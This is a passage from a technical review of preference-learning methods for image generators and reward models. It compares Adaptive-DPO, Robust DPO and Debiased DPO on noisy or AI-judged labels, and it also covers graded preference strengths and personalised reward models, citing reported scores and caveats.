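For Stable Diffusion 1.5, k is 10, so a pair with u = 0.1 gets half the normal weight. The method also requires a wider gap on pairs that look reliable, but this raised the ImageReward score only from 0.41 to 0.43.

Because u is the product of the two measures, it is zero when every copy contradicts a label by the same amount: the variance is zero, and the pair keeps its full weight. The method therefore targets labels that the copies contradict by differing amounts. When the researchers deliberately reversed 20% of labels, the share of reversed labels rose with u, so the measure does find some of them.

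They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with each method and graded the pictures with ImageReward. The untuned generator scored −0.15.

| Labels reversed on purpose | DPO | Robust DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.31 |

Robust DPO gained little even against randomly flipped labels, the kind of error it assumes. Zhang and colleagues say it brings no improvement on real data. That is slightly too harsh, since it raised the score from 0.16 to 0.20 here and from 0.87 to 0.93 on the larger SDXL. Adaptive-DPO scored 0.95 on SDXL, only slightly higher than Robust DPO.

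On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Adaptive-DPO did better with 30% of labels reversed than ordinary DPO did with none reversed. It must therefore have done more than ignore the added errors. Pick-a-Pic may already have contained many harmful labels, or the lower weights Adaptive-DPO gives some pairs may have prevented some of the damage that DPO can do even with good labels. Training only on the winning pictures scored 0.31, also well above ordinary DPO. Giving the same weights to randomly chosen pairs would show how much the choice of pairs matters.

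All these grades come from learned scoring models. In the March 2025 version of the paper, no people rated the images generated after tuning, so it isn't clear that viewers would notice the improvement.

Adaptive-DPO could also suppress minority tastes, because it treats unusual preferences the same way as labeling mistakes. In the workout-music example, where 30% of listeners prefer guitar to technopop, halving the weight of the guitar votes would cut their effective share to 18%. With the KL weight β at 0.5, the generator would then make guitar music 4% of the time instead of 16%.

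SelectiveRM, Pan and colleagues' method for text reward models that score one reply at a time, carries a similar risk. It compares each label with the model's predictions for replies of similar meaning and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The developer has to choose what fraction of labels to keep, which again requires a guess at the error rate. Unusual but sincere ratings would be among the first labels removed.

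### Correcting an AI judge with human votes

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* deals with a different source of error. A developer has human votes on some pairs and cheap labels from an AI judge on all of them. If the judge prefers illustrations to photographs, mixing the two kinds of label will teach the generator that preference. The debiased loss uses the human votes to measure and remove the judge's error:

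loss = average over all pairs of L(AI label) + average over human-labelled pairs of [L(human label) − L(AI label)]

L is the DPO loss for the given label. The second average estimates how much the AI labels distort the first one. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the distortion cancels on average, however inaccurate the AI judge is.

The researchers took 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, kept human votes on 1,250 and had the model Qwen2.5-VL label the rest. Besides using automatic scores, they had about 20 raters compare some 800 pairs of pictures without knowing which generator had made them. Leaving out ties, the raters preferred debiased training to plain mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality, 54.1% for general preference and 53.4% for fit to the prompt, though the last result could be due to chance.

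The correction helped most when the AI judge was biased. On Pick-a-Pic, where the judge agreed with people on 83% of pairs, the correction raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 21.71 to 21.91. On HPDv2, where the judge agreed with people on 93% of pairs, the score rose only from 21.69 to 21.71.

Useless labels can still do harm after debiasing. When the researchers replaced the AI labels with random ones, the debiased generator scored 21.65, lower than the 21.76 from the 1,250 human votes alone. The random labels cancelled out on average but still added noise. The method also treats the human votes as correct, so any bias the raters share will remain.

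### Using the strength of a preference

Some annotators say how much better one output is, as well as which one they prefer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* builds this into the reward model by learning where raters draw the line between answers such as "slightly better" and "better". If t₁ and t₂ are the lower and upper boundaries for "slightly better", then

P("A is slightly better") = σ(t₂ − d) − σ(t₁ − d)

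Suppose the boundaries lie at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in each direction and A's score is 1 point higher than B's. The model then predicts that 20% of raters will call a tie, 24% will call A slightly better, 26% better and 12% much better, and 18% will favour B. Under the model, a vote that B is slightly better is more likely than a vote that B is much better, so it changes the scores less.

The researchers tested this only on text. They trained three language models on each of two preference sets and compared their method with simpler ways of using the same answers. Averaged over the six combinations, accuracy on the RewardBench test was 78.5% with learned boundaries, 76.8% when strong preferences counted for more, and 73.8% with soft labels, which came last. The learned boundaries gave the best average in only three of the six combinations. The researchers set the soft labels by hand, from 65% for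 a negligible preference to 95% for a strong one, so the labels may have matched the raters badly.

These methods still work well when raters use the scale differently from what the developer intended. Shifting every label by one level left accuracy almost unchanged. The paper also reports much less confident mistakes than with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. When the model preferred the wrong option, the average gap between the two scores fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Part of that drop could be a difference in scale, because dividing all the scores by a constant would shrink the gaps without changing any choice.

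The method could be tried on speech, since the SpeechJudge annotators recorded whether a clip was slightly or much more natural.

### Treating disagreement as taste

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular person will choose. It might add a personal term to the shared score:

score for person i = r(x) + u_i · v(x)

Here v(x) describes features of the output, such as how electronic the music sounds, and u_i is how much person i likes each feature. A guitar fan and a technopop fan can then disagree without either vote being a labeling error. Learning u_i requires data that records who cast each vote.

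The number of votes needed to identify a person's taste depends on how often different tastes lead to different choices. If two tastes are equally common and people follow their own 80% of the time when the two conflict, the majority of three such votes identifies a person's taste 90% of the time, and the majority of five does so 94% of the time. But if the tastes conflict on only one pair in five, collecting five useful votes takes about 25 comparisons. Distinguishing several independent tastes would take more. Paid annotators often supply thousands of votes, but an ordinary user may supply fewer than 25.

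In *PluriHarms*, the raters' recorded traits explained little of their disagreement, so a short questionnaire about the raters themselves may be a poor substitute for their votes, even though it would cost less.

### Better training or better labels

*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* offers the clearest comparison because it also trained a generator on human votes for all 5,000 pairs. On PickScore, debiased training closed 96% to 100% of the gap between plain mixing and this fully human version. People saw more of a difference between the debiased and fully human versions. In general preference, they chose the fully human version over the debiased one 54.0% of the time, and over plain mixing 56.3% of the time. With a quarter of the human votes, debiasing gave perhaps half to two-thirds of the improvement that the extra votes would have, though the margins of error are wide.

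Training on more human votes didn't always help. The researchers sorted Pick-a-Pic's pairs by how clearly PickScore separated the two pictures, then added them to the training data, clearest first. The generator's PickScore fell as they added the less clear pairs, even when all the labels were human votes. They used PickScore both to choose the pairs and to grade the results, which may exaggerate the effect.

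Zhang and colleagues compared Adaptive-DPO with cleaning the labels before training. They cleaned the labels by taking a majority vote on every pair among four learned scores and the original rater. Training on the cleaned labels raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's ImageReward score from 0.16 to 0.32, compared with 0.43 for Adaptive-DPO. Cleaning should have had an advantage on this measure, because ImageReward was one of the four scores used for relabelling. Adaptive-DPO also took slightly less computing time, 32 hours against 35. Fresh human votes might have done better than this automatic relabelling.

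When label errors are random, correcting them adds information that no loss function can supply. By the flip formula, cutting the share of reversed labels from 20% to 10% makes a data set about 1.8 times as informative. Robust DPO can restore the right score gaps on average, but Chowdhury and colleagues prove that it still needs roughly as many extra comparisons as the formula predicts.
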